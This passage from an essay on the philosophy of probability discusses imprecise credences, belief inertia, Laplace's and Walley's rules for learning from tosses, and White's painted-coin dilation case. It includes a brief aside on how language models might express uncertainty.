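How people bet gives some support to the distinction. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. The same people would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of precise credences explains both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires black to be more probable than red, since yellow wins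 either bet.

A credal set gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and black a range from 0 to 2/3. It gives "black or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3 and "red or yellow" a range from 1/3 to 1. In both choices, people prefer the bet whose probability they know. But this pattern may be less common than researchers once believed, and some economists attribute it to suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

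### Slight evidence

Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. An indifferent person has judged the options equally good, so any small improvement to one should settle the choice. The same improvement may not settle it for an undecided person, who has made no such judgement.

The same test works for evidence. Suppose a hint is 10% more likely if A is the longer river than if it isn't. A person with a credence of 0.5 moves to about 0.52 and should now think A is more likely to be longer. A person with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 moves to about 0.22 to 0.81. Every credence function in the set has changed, but the range still has values on both sides of one half, so the person still leans neither way. Evidence four times as likely if A is longer would raise the whole range to at least one half.

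This argument is more convincing for some questions than for others. When we know exactly the same things about two rivers, it seems natural to let a slight hint decide. If a bet on A paid 101 dollars and a bet on B paid 100, most people would surely take the bet on A, though a range of 0.2 to 0.8 gives them no reason to. But for "Is river A longer than 300 kilometres?", a vague recollection that rivers in the region are short may leave someone as undecided as before. The case for an even split is strongest when the alternatives are symmetrical, which they aren't in most questions.

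### Choosing a number for no reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone's credence that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.7497. A fair coin has a probability of exactly 0.75 of landing heads at least once in two tosses, so someone with a credence of 0.7497 must think the warming is less likely than that. It is hard to see what evidence could support such a fine comparison.

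Elga gives an odder example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste from a bag, and we have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. We don't even have an obvious list of alternatives to divide our credence among. A defender of ranges would include every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude, instead of picking one.

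One objection to imprecise credences is that people often have to decide, and a decision requires a best guess. A defender can grant that someone forced to name a number will name one, but deny that it describes what they believed beforehand. The person may also decide without naming a number, for example by picking the option whose worst result is least bad.

A second objection is that skilled forecasters who give exact probabilities for political events do better than chance, so numbers that feel like guesses can still carry information. This is a good reason not to use very wide ranges wherever evidence feels thin. It is a weaker reason to give exact numbers on questions unlike those the forecaster has a record of answering, and it doesn't show that the third decimal place is informative.

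Others point out that every learner must start somewhere, that no starting point works best in all possible worlds, and that using a set of starting points is also a choice. Defenders of imprecise credences answer that including several equally reasonable starting points at least avoids favouring one of them for no reason.

### Norton: believing a claim and its negation equally

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, accepts the principle of indifference but denies that a probability can represent complete ignorance. He imagines a coded message, a number from 1 to 16, where each number stands for one logical combination of "land" and "sea". In codebook A, 6 means "sea". We then learn that the sender is using codebook B, in which every number stands for the negation of its meaning in codebook A, so 6 means "not sea". If we are ignorant enough, Norton argues, the change should not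 affect how strongly we believe the message that 6 stands for. We must therefore believe "sea" and "not sea" equally, and likewise any other claim that logic alone doesn't settle.

Norton adds that nobody should believe a claim less than another claim that entails it. Apply this to the length of river A:

- "Longer than 600 kilometres" entails "longer than 300", so we believe the second at least as strongly as the first.
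- We believe "longer than 300" and its negation, "at most 300", equally.
- "At most 300" entails "at most 600", so we believe "at most 600" at least as strongly.
- "At most 600" is the negation of "longer than 600", so we believe these two equally.

The chain ends where it began, so all four claims have the same degree of belief. Norton extends the result to claims that don't entail one another by comparing each with their conjunction. Under complete ignorance, every claim that is neither logically true nor logically false then has the same value, which he calls *I*.

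*I* cannot be a probability. If a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and each answer is as credible as its negation, then each would have probability 1/2 and the three would sum to 3/2, which is more than 1, as happened with the colours of the book. Norton keeps the principle of indifference, which Keynes restricted, and gives up the rule that credences add.

He also argues that Jaynes's method breaks down when ignorance is deep enough. Suppose we know only that a quantity *x* lies between 0 and 1. Replacing *x* with 1 − *x* seems to leave the problem unchanged, which makes *x* as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. Replacing *x* with 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²) also gives a quantity between 0 and 1, and doing so twice returns the original *x*. If this leaves the problem unchanged too, *x* is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Together, these two requirements mean that *x* has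 zero probability of lying between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument with values other than 0.5 rules out the rest of the range.

However, the code books are less symmetrical than they look. In Book A, message 2 is "land and sea" and message 7 is "land", so 2 entails 7. In Book B, message 7 is "not land" and message 2 is "not both land and sea", so 7 entails 2. Someone who understands the messages could reasonably be more confident of whichever is logically weaker. Norton answers that the swap relabels the same claims and undoes itself when repeated, which is all his principle requires. This shows that the swap fits his definition of symmetry, but not that an ignorant person should disregard logical strength.

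### Benétreau-Dupin: how much of this a credal set can do

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, shares Norton's complaint about single probabilities. If you spread your credence equally over 20,000 possible word counts for *The Tempest*, you give "exactly 16,633 words" a probability of 1/20,000. You would also give a tiny probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. You would be astonished to learn that he wrote the screenplay, but not that the play has 16,633 words. A low probability can reflect strong evidence against a claim or merely a large number of alternatives.

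The set of all probability functions meets every condition that Norton sets. Each claim that logic leaves open has the same range as its negation, and "Ireland or Great Britain" has the same range as "Ireland". Describing cubes by area instead of length changes nothing either. But Benétreau-Dupin rejects this set as a starting point for inquiry, because inconclusive evidence can never narrow a range of 0 to 1. He prefers smaller sets, such as one with three functions, applied here to the man's country:

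| | France | Ireland | Great Britain | Ireland or Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Second function | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Third function | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

No country is more probable than another, or than its negation, under every function. But every function does give "Ireland or Great Britain" a higher probability than "Ireland", which conflicts with Norton's *I*. Benétreau-Dupin notes that we could avoid this by preferring one claim to another only if its lowest probability exceeds the other's highest, though he admits this rule is very demanding. It also seems unnecessary, because a ticket that wins on either of two countries is plainly better than a ticket that wins on only one of them.

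Norton objects that ignorance means holding no belief, whereas a credal set represents someone who holds every belief at once. Benétreau-Dupin replies that the person holds only what all the functions in the set have in common, and has no particular belief where they disagree. This answers the objection if we treat the set as describing one attitude rather than listing several.

His own test for ignorance requires that if one function in the set gives a claim some probability, another must give the claim's negation the same probability. Oddly, a set with the values 0.49 and 0.51 passes while one with 0.1 and 0.8 fails, because the test detects balance and doesn't measure how much evidence there is.

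The advantage of credal sets is clearer in Benétreau-Dupin's treatment of the Doomsday argument, which predicts how many humans will ever live from how many have lived so far. If you treat your place in the order of births as random and use a standard starting distribution for the total, you should be 95% confident that the total is less than 20 times the number born so far. Benétreau-Dupin finds it suspicious that ignorance should yield such a forecast. The same reasoning yields no forecast if you use a suitable infinite set of starting distributions instead.

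### Two readings of a credal set

A credal set can be read in two ways. The person may have an exact credence that we have measured badly, with each function in the set a guess about it, just as a stone has an exact weight even if crude scales show only that it weighs between 2 and 3 kilograms. Or the attitude itself may be indeterminate, so that better measurement would not reveal an exact number. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, defends the second reading and warns against assuming that the first always applies.

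Ellsberg's urn shows the difference between an unknown credence and an indeterminate one. A person with an exact but unknown credence in black should use it in both choices, so preferring red in one and "black or yellow" in the other is a mistake. If the credence is indeterminate, each of those options is best according to some probability function in the set, and the person may choose both. Levi thinks that even a reasoner with unlimited memory and computing power should sometimes be in an indeterminate state, because the evidence may not justify any exact number.

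Either reading could in principle apply to a language model. For a given prompt, the model computes one exact probability for each possible next token, but these are probabilities of text, not of river lengths. The first reading requires the model to have an exact credence about the rivers, which token probabilities, sample frequencies and stated confidence all measure with some error. The experiments described earlier give little support for such a credence, since different ways of asking for confidence gave results that barely agreed, and the token score of the same answer depended heavily on the text before it.

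But unstable answers are not evidence of an indeterminate attitude either. A model that picks whichever river comes first has a definite tendency in each order, and that tendency reverses when the order does. Better evidence would be a model that, however the questions are worded, declines both sides of a bet on the rivers, remains undecided after a slight hint, and still accepts favourable bets on the fair coin. Refusing bets would be weak evidence on its own, because developers can train a model to be cautious about betting.

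Credal sets also have a use that doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. Levi distinguishes the state of belief a person is committed to from how well the person fulfills that commitment. Similarly, a developer could treat a range as the right answer for a model to give when its information doesn't support a single number.

### Are the endpoints arbitrary too?

Evidence sometimes fixes the endpoints of an interval. This partly answers the objection that someone who finds 0.6 arbitrary may find "0.4 to 0.7" worse, since it contains two arbitrary numbers. For Ellsberg's urn, the range for drawing a black ball is exactly 0 to 2/3. If two claims have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and we know nothing about how they are related, the probability that both are true is between 0.3 and 0.6.

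A general rule for setting endpoints is harder to find. White formulated, but did not endorse, a rule that a person's range should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open. For a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. Mahtani describes a case that led Joyce to weaken the rule. In this case, the coin came from a bag in which every biased coin had a partner with the opposite bias. A credence of exactly one half then seems permissible, even though the coin's chance of heads could still be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The rule gives an even worse result for the rivers. Their lengths are already settled, so the chance that A is longer is either 0 or 1, and the range would stay at 0 to 1 even after a fairly reliable witness said A was longer.

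Many defenders therefore accept that the endpoints are partly arbitrary. They compare an imprecise credence to a heap of sand, which has no exact minimum number of grains, and attribute the sharp endpoints to the mathematical model rather than the belief. Critics ask why we should then stop at a set of probabilities, when we could use a set of sets, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. For example, we can ignore the moon's gravity when calculating the path of a cannonball, but not when predicting tides.

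A defender of single credences can say the same about 0.6 and treat its exactness as a harmless simplification. This weakens the argument from arbitrariness but doesn't affect the argument from slight evidence. However loosely we interpret 0.5, a single number cannot represent a person who stays undecided after a hint in favour of one side. Complete ignorance avoids the problem of endpoints, since 0 and 1 are the only candidates, but the range from 0 to 1 is the only one that inconclusive evidence can never narrow.

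## Two other views: one credence with a measure of its stability, and no credence at all

Defenders of single credences can answer that one number isn't meant to represent all of a person's uncertainty. If someone has a credence of one half in "A is longer", their other credences can show how little evidence it is based on.

Suppose the credence that the next toss lands heads is 0.5 for each of two coins. Nobody has tested the first coin, so every bias (every long-run share of heads) is equally likely. A laboratory has tossed the second many times, and its bias is almost certainly close to one half. Statisticians describe such beliefs with *beta distributions*, curves that spread probability over the possible biases. Beta(*a*, *b*) gives heads on the next toss a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each observed head adds 1 to *a*, and each tail adds 1 to *b*. The untested coin gets the flat curve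 Beta(1, 1), and the tested coin gets Beta(500, 500), which puts 95% of its probability on biases between about 0.47 and 0.53.

Now suppose each coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. The untested coin's curve becomes Beta(8, 4), and the credence in heads rises to 8/12, or about 0.67. The tested coin's curve becomes Beta(507, 503), and the credence rises only to 0.502. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this kind of stability *resiliency*.

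A person with single credences treats the two coins differently even before any further tosses, but only in bets that involve more than one toss. Their probability of two heads in a row is 1/3 for the untested coin and almost exactly 1/4 for the tested one, because a first head is evidence that the untested coin favours heads.

River A either is longer or isn't, so the rivers have no bias to spread probability over. A credence is stable if new evidence would move it little, and it can be stable only relative to some source of evidence. An atlas would move the credence about the rivers further than the report about the countries each river crosses, and another hour of thinking about the names would probably not move it at all.

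This suggests that a forecaster could report a best estimate and the change they expect from a stated amount of work, such as "12%, but a day in the archives would probably move that by five points", instead of a range such as "between 5% and 30%". A language model could answer the river question with "50%, but an atlas would settle it". A bare range leaves out the best estimate and is harder to interpret, because it might be a credal set or a guess about where an expert's estimate would fall. Rounding the estimate to seem modest also loses information. Three independent events at 12% each have a joint probability of 0.17%, but rounding each to 10% first gives 0.1%. The drawback of reporting stability is that the forecaster must also estimate it, and that estimate may be as rough as the first.

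### Carr: uncertainty about what to believe

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that murky evidence at most requires uncertainty about which credence is right. It never requires an imprecise credence. She starts from the problem of endpoints. In Elga's example of the bag with the jellyfish, why should the credence in more toothpaste run from 0.2 to 0.8, and not from 0.2 to 0.80001? She considers three answers:

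- The evidence permits many different ranges. But then a defender of single credences can equally say that it permits many different numbers.
- The range should be 0 to 1 whenever we don't know the objective chance. But we almost never know a chance exactly, so nearly all our uncertain credences would be 0 to 1, and we could hardly be more confident of one thing than another.
- The range has vague edges, so probabilities near the edge count for less than those in the middle.

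Carr thinks vague edges are the best of these answers, but her main argument is that they lead back to a single credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a credal set as a committee with one probability function per member. Vague edges give some members more votes than others. Suppose three members put the probability of toothpaste at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and have a quarter, a half and a quarter of the votes. The weighted average is 0.525, and a person could use it in every decision as they would an ordinary credence. The votes presumably reflect how well each member's opinion fits the evidence. But people already have credences about what their evidence supports, so the weighted range amounts to a single credence plus ordinary uncertainty about whether it is the right one.

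Carr uses the same idea against an argument of Joyce's. If every bias of an untested coin is equally likely, every number of heads in 100 tosses is equally likely too, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101, slightly higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce finds it absurd that such thin evidence could make it a plain mistake to prefer the bet on the die. Carr agrees that we can't be sure it's a mistake, but she thinks a person can have a credence of 17/101, bet accordingly, and still doubt that the evidence justifies it.

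Others object that when the evidence supports no exact number, a credence shouldn't be exact either. Carr replies with an analogy. Suppose I promise you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers tomorrow, and the pair you wear is borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but it doesn't follow that I should do something that only borderline counts as paying you, such as hiding £100 nearby. Likewise, Carr argues, it may be indeterminate which exact credence a person should have, even though they should have an exact one.

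The comparison with a debt shows that exact credences are compatible with indeterminate evidence. But I owe you either £100 or nothing, with no third kind of payment available, while the dispute about credences is over whether a third kind of attitude is available. Carr's view also doesn't help anyone choose an exact credence. She holds that a person with murky evidence should be uncertain which credences are rational, and that her view would undermine itself if it then recommended one.

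### Lyon: best guesses and ranges together

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, also gives different probabilities different weights, but he denies that the weights are credences about anything. He thinks credences are often vague, and should be, because much evidence is vague. If someone tells you that *about* 30 of 100 balls in an urn are black and the rest are red or blue, no exact range of probabilities for drawing a blue ball fits what you know. He represents his own credence in rain by the curve Beta(21, 6), which peaks at 0.8. The height of the curve at a given probability is the degree to which that probability belongs to his credence, much as a shade of orange can be red to some degree. The peak summarises where the credence lies, and a range such as 0.55 to 0.95 summarises its spread.

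If both summaries are informative, asking for both should improve forecasts. Lyon tested this on 350 people recruited online, who answered 30 questions about politics, album sales, the Academy Awards and other events up to a month away. For each question they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Lyon then averaged the best guesses, once with equal weights and once with each guess weighted by 1 minus the width of that person's range. For example, if Ann's best guess is 0.8 with a range of 0.7 to 0.9, and Bob's is 0.4 with a range of 0.1 to 0.7, Ann gets a weight of 0.8 and Bob 0.4. The equal-weight average is 0.6, and the weighted average is about 0.67.

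Weighting by width improved the Brier score by 7.6% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 11.1%. Lyon also tried replacing the best guesses with the midpoints of the ranges, still weighted by width. That improved the score by only 4.8%, so the best guesses contained information that the ranges lacked.

The result is good evidence that people can tell, to some extent, which of their guesses rest on more information. But people whose guesses are close to 0 or 1 have less room for a wide range, so the weighting also favours extreme guesses. Some of the gain may come from this, since the average of many people's forecasts is often too moderate. The experiment also doesn't favour Lyon's account of the weights over Carr's, because a person could produce a wide range either by consulting a vague credence or by estimating how far a precise one would move.

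### What a spread of probabilities leaves out

Defenders of imprecise credences object that a curve affects any single bet only through its average. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both make 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the next toss lands heads. In Ellsberg's urn, any curve that treats black and yellow alike gives black an average probability of 1/3, the same as red, so it can't explain why many people would rather bet on red. Someone who relies on stability must call that preference a mistake or explain it by something other than credence, such as a dislike of unknown odds.

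The two approaches also disagree about whether someone with little evidence should be quick to take sides. After seeing a single head, someone with a flat curve will favour heads, while someone with a wide credal set may stay undecided, as with the slight hint about the rivers. For the coin, the curve seems to give the better answer, since anyone offered even odds after seeing one head would surely bet on heads. Its answer is less convincing for the bag with the jellyfish, where people may have no idea what the next object would be evidence of.

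The more serious objection is that someone has to choose the curve, and in ignorance nothing guides the choice. Three curves that all start at 0.5 learn at very different speeds:

| Starting curve | Credence after one head in one toss | Credence after seven heads in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Choosing Beta(1, 1) because it is flat applies the principle of indifference to biases and has the same problem as before, because a curve that is flat over the bias isn't flat over its square. Spreading probability over the three curves doesn't help either, because the result is another single curve. A credal set can contain all three, although someone still has to decide which curves to include. So a measure of stability is useful when there is some evidence about how fast to learn, as there is for ordinary coins,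 but with no evidence at all it is as arbitrary as the credence.

### Suspended judgement

Lyon himself thinks every model fails in total ignorance because there is nothing for it to represent. He assumes, without arguing for it, that a credence should match the character of the evidence, so we should have a vague credence when the evidence is vague and no credence when there is no evidence.

Having no credence could mean several things. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, distinguishes suspending judgement from merely lacking a belief. Before reading her paper, hardly anyone had a belief about whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they weren't suspending judgement about it either. Thinking about a question without forming a belief isn't enough to suspend judgement. Friedman imagines two readers who consider whether her mother was a juror in a bank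 robbery trial in late 1970. One sees that they have no relevant evidence and reaches a verdict of "undecided". The other is interrupted and drops the question. Neither has a belief, but only the first has suspended judgement. Friedman concludes that suspending is an attitude in its own right, one that represents a person's indecision.

A Bayesian would like to express this attitude as credences. Hájek (1998), in *Agnosticism meets Bayesianism*, associates agnosticism with middling probabilities, belief with high ones and disbelief with low ones. He also notes that an agnostic about God whose range of probabilities starts at 0 could never become a believer, because evidence can't raise a probability of 0.

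The translation must specify which credences are middling. In *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, del Rio (2022) points out that including only a credence of exactly one half is too narrow. If a large lottery has one more winning ticket than losing tickets, a ticket holder's credence in winning should be slightly above one half, but they should surely still suspend judgement about whether they will win.

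He then takes up an argument from another of Friedman's papers, which shows that any wider band also fails unless it includes everything between 0 and 1. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the shapes of snowflakes has to say whether each of several snowflakes matches a drawing. They may suspend judgement about each one, and also about whether *all* of them match and whether *at least one* does, because they have no evidence about any of these claims. But if their credence that each snowflake matches is one half, independently of the others, then with only four snowflakes their credence that all of them match is 1/16, and their credence that at least one does is 15/16. Both are outside the band if middling means 0.1 to 0.9.

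Someone this ignorant shouldn't treat the snowflakes as independent, because one match is evidence that the shape is common. If every possible share of matching snowflakes is equally likely, the credence that all *n* match is 1/(*n* + 1). The argument then needs ten snowflakes instead of four, but with enough snowflakes it still works for any band.

If every credence strictly between 0 and 1 counted as suspended judgement, only certainty would count as belief. But as del Rio observes, we can reasonably believe that a given ticket in a million-ticket raffle will lose, although our credence should be 0.999999. A Bayesian could instead say that the person should doubt that all the snowflakes match, rather than suspend judgement, because it is a bold claim. But for all this person knows, every snowflake has the same shape. "Suspended judgement" seems to describe how little evidence the person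 has, which the size of a credence doesn't measure.

Friedman also argues that people may suspend judgement even about claims to which they must give a credence of 0. A table could have any of uncountably many exact lengths, and all but countably many of them must get 0 or the credences would sum to more than 1. Yet someone with no evidence about the table may suspend judgement about any exact length. In *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, del Rio (2022) replies that coherence requires some lengths to get 0 but doesn't require it of any particular length.

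He also distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that the argument treats as the same. Someone with a ticket in a lottery with uncountably many tickets and one winner knows what the possibilities are and that exactly one is true. Someone with a mystery ticket, which may not be for a lottery, knows much less. The river question is like the lottery because we know the possible answers, while the bag with the jellyfish is more like the mystery ticket.

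Even if Friedman is right that suspending judgement is not the same as having any particular credence, a person can do both. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can suspend judgement about whether it will land heads and still have a credence of exactly one half. So suspended judgement alone doesn't distinguish the rivers from the coin. To distinguish them, we need a reason to think that the person has no credence about the rivers.

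### Reasons to decline, and what choices reveal

One good reason to decline to give a probability is that the question is ill-posed. The length of a river depends on which tributary counts as its source. If river A is longer than river B by one convention and shorter by another, "Is A longer?" has no answer until someone picks a convention. Replying with a probability such as 50% would hide this problem by suggesting that more facts about the rivers could settle the question.

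A person may also be unable to conceive of the true answer. A physicist who was asked in 1850 what makes the sun shine could have divided their credence among chemical burning, falling meteors and "something else". They couldn't have given any to nuclear fusion, because nobody had the concept. Their credence in "something else" doesn't determine how to divide that share among ideas they have never had. Credences of this kind can also change without new evidence, when someone thinks of another possibility.

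Many Bayesians reply that people have credences whether or not they are willing to state them, because their choices reveal them. Someone might be offered a choice between winning 100 dollars if river A is longer and winning 100 dollars if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is black. If they bet on the river when the urn holds 30 black balls and on the urn when it holds 70, their credence in "A is longer" lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and further choices will narrow it down. Theorems support this by showing that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, we can represent the person as maximising expected value with a unique probability function. Carr notes that if credences are whatever best explains and justifies someone's choices, imprecise credences then add nothing.

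But those rules usually require that, of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is undecided in Kaplan's sense does neither, and may pick the urn only because they have to pick something. Carr also discusses a reply by Hájek and Michael Smithson, who argue that many probability functions fit equally well with the choices a finite creature is disposed to make, so a set of them may be the most accurate description. Carr finds this compelling as a point about how to describe people, but denies that it shows evidence can ever require an imprecise credence.

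The appeal to choices is most convincing for questions like the one about the rivers, where the possible answers are known and an atlas can settle the bet. If the question is ill-posed, nobody can determine who has won. Nobody could have offered the physicist of 1850 a bet on nuclear fusion without first explaining fusion, which would have given them a concept they lacked when they declined to answer.

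## Learning and betting from a state of ignorance

People seldom stay completely ignorant, and they often have to act before they know much. An account of ignorance should therefore cover how a person with no evidence ought to respond when they get some, and which bets they may refuse until then.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's *rule of succession* gives the probability of heads on the next toss of a coin of unknown bias as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* heads in *n* tosses.

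We can derive it without calculus. We drop a point at random on a line one metre long and let its distance in metres from the left end be the coin's bias, so every bias is equally likely. To toss the coin, we drop another point at random and call the toss heads if it lands to the left of the bias point. With a bias of 0.3, this happens 30% of the time.

After ten tosses there are eleven points on the line and twelve gaps, counting the two at the ends. We know the results of the tosses but not where the points lie. Since we dropped every point in the same way, the next one is as likely to be first from the left as second, third or twelfth, so it is equally likely to land in each gap. If seven tosses came up heads, seven points lie to the left of the bias point, and so do eight of the twelve gaps. The probability that the next toss comes up heads is therefore 8/12, or about 0.67. In general,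 *n* tosses with *k* heads leave *n* + 2 gaps, of which *k* + 1 are to the left of the bias point, so the probability is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The formula works as if the coin had already landed once on each side. Those two imaginary tosses soon make little difference, and after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses the probability of heads is 0.6996. So a person who starts from indifference can learn from experience, provided they are indifferent over the coin's possible biases and not over sequences of tosses. Myrvold's criticism was of indifference over sequences.

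The probability also depends on the number of possible outcomes. If a bag holds marbles of several colours, the usual extension of the rule adds one imaginary draw of each colour to the real draws. Suppose one of six draws with replacement was red. The probability of red on the next draw is 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", 2/10 if there are four colours, and 2/17 if there are eleven.

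### Belief inertia

A person with a vacuous credence has more trouble learning. The report about the countries the rivers cross is three times as likely if A is the longer river, so it multiplies the odds on A by three. A probability function that gave A 0.1 rises to 0.25, and one that gave it 0.5 rises to 0.75. Every function that gave A a probability strictly between 0 and 1 moves up. But some function started low enough to end at 0.1, another low enough to end at 0.01, and so on, so the range still runs from 0 to 1. The same happens with any evidence that doesn't settle the question. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

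It also affects the coin of unknown bias if the credal set contains every beta distribution. After seven heads in ten tosses, Beta(*a*, *b*) gives heads a probability of (*a* + 7)/(*a* + *b* + 10), which can be as close to 0 or 1 as we like if *a* or *b* is large enough:

| Starting curve | Before any toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
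| Beta(1000, 1) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.85 |
| Beta(1, 1000) | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.35 |
| Beta(1, 1000000) | 0.000001 | 0.000008 | 0.0007 |

Enough tosses would bring any one of these curves close to the coin's true bias, but no number of tosses is enough for all the curves in the set, because some would always need more.

Joyce accepts this result. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change their opinion, and that "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". This is plausible for the bag with the jellyfish but much harder to accept for a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, since almost anyone would be confident that its bias is close to one half.

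Joyce mentions, but doesn't endorse, excluding functions that start too close to 0 or 1 and functions that rule out some interval of biases in advance. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that this isn't enough. Suppose we keep only functions that start between 0.1 and 0.9. One of them is Beta(800000, 200000), which starts at 0.8 and has barely moved after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. The set contains a function that changes just as slowly for every other value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the range can never become narrower than it was at the start. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of *a* to *b* instead, but that also restricts only where the functions start and doesn't exclude the ones that change slowly.

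He also argues that inertia would affect nearly every credence. Joyce wants the credal set to contain every function compatible with the evidence, and before any evidence arrives that is almost every function. We may require each function to match known chances, so that it gives heads one half on the assumption that the chance of heads is one half. But this doesn't determine how likely the assumption is. To infer it from the coin's shape, a person must already be confident that the time of day, for example, makes no difference, and their credence in that also starts at 0 to 1. Asking an expert doesn't help, because the person must first be confident that they are asking an expert. Vallinder concludes that every credence would stay at 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically entailed the claim or its negation, so we couldn't have a credence of one half in heads even for the coin that a laboratory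 had tested.

Xu (2025) argues in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* that inertia can also make a person's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after the evidence came in. Two people could then disagree even if they consider the same possibilities and have the same evidence.

### Walley's learning constant

Stubbornness depends on *a* + *b*, which acts as a number of imaginary tosses. Walley addresses this by fixing the total at some number *s*, the *learning constant*, and letting the share of heads among the imaginary tosses vary freely. After *k* heads in *n* real tosses, the probability of heads ranges from *k*/(*n* + *s*), if none of the imaginary tosses were heads, to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*), if all of them were. With *s* = 2, seven heads in ten tosses give a range of 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.58 to 0.75, with Laplace's 0.67 in the middle. After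 70 heads in 100 tosses, the range narrows to between 0.69 and 0.71.

Before the first toss, the range for heads still runs from 0 to 1. It can shrink after tosses because the functions near the ends now change enough in response to evidence. For example, a function that initially assigns heads a probability of 0.0001 assigns it about a third after a single head.

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley also wanted predictions that don't depend on how we list the possible outcomes, since we may not know what they are. His range for the bag of marbles meets this condition. If one of six draws is red, the probability that the next is red ranges from 0.125 to 0.375, whether we distinguish two colours or eleven.

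But the choice of *s* matters a great deal with little data:

| Learning constant *s* | Range after 7 heads in 10 | Heads in a row before the whole range reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 10 |

After seven heads in ten tosses, someone with *s* = 2 thinks heads more likely than tails on the next toss, while someone with *s* = 10 is still undecided. Including every value of *s* up to some maximum doesn't solve this problem, because the maximum then determines the range. With no maximum, inertia returns, and the range doesn't narrow however many tosses are observed.

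Fixing *s* also gives the person opinions about how the tosses are related. Whatever the coin's bias, its first two tosses have at least an even chance of matching. With *s* = 2, every function in Walley's set gives a match a probability of at least 2/3. So a person who would pay nothing for a ticket on heads should pay up to 66 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if the two tosses match. The set-up justifies only 50 cents of that price, and the other 16 come from the choice of *s*.

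Some arbitrariness therefore returns, though less than before. Walley's user has to choose how fast to learn, but not where to start or how to divide the outcomes. Laplace's rule fixes the starting point and the speed of learning once someone has chosen how to divide the outcomes. Vallinder thinks the trade-off is unavoidable because any restriction strong enough to permit learning goes beyond the evidence, which was the original complaint against the principle of indifference. He suggests treating the degree of caution as partly a matter of taste, so that evidence permits imprecise credences without requiring them. He also suggests giving the functions in the set weights that change with the evidence. Weights make learning possible again, but Carr's argument about vague edges applies to them, since a weighted set yields an average that works like a single credence.

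Another proposal, Alpha Cut, changes how the set responds to evidence. It discards functions that gave the observed evidence a much lower probability than the best function did. If we discard those that gave the ten tosses less than a tenth of the best function's probability, the range for the coin narrows from 0 to 1 to about 0.37 to 0.93. The choice of a tenth is also arbitrary, and Vallinder objects that the results of a similar rule can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2026) compare Alpha Cut with ordinary updating and a third method, Calibration. They find that Alpha Cut has problems with representing ambiguity, with coherence and with performance, and that more promising alternatives exist.

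### The painted coin

With belief inertia, evidence that should narrow a range has no effect. In a case that White devised, evidence that seems irrelevant widens one.

A friend who knows which river is longer has a fair coin. She paints over both sides so that you can't tell heads from tails. Then she writes "A is longer" on one side and "A is not longer" on the other, with the true sentence on the heads side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "A is longer" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

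Before you look, every function in your credal set gives heads a probability of one half. Consider one that gives "A is longer" a probability of *x*.

- If A is longer, that sentence is on the heads side and shows when the coin lands heads. The probability that A is longer and the coin lands heads is *x*/2.
- If A is not longer, the sentence is on the tails side and shows when the coin lands tails. The probability of this combination is (1 − *x*)/2.
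- The two probabilities sum to one half, and the first is a share *x* of that half. Once you see "A is longer", the function therefore gives heads a probability of *x*.

You know nothing about the rivers, so *x* takes every value from 0 to 1, and your credence in heads widens from exactly one half to that whole range. If the coin had shown "A is not longer", each function would have assigned heads 1 − *x*, and your credence would have widened just as much. This widening is called *dilation*.

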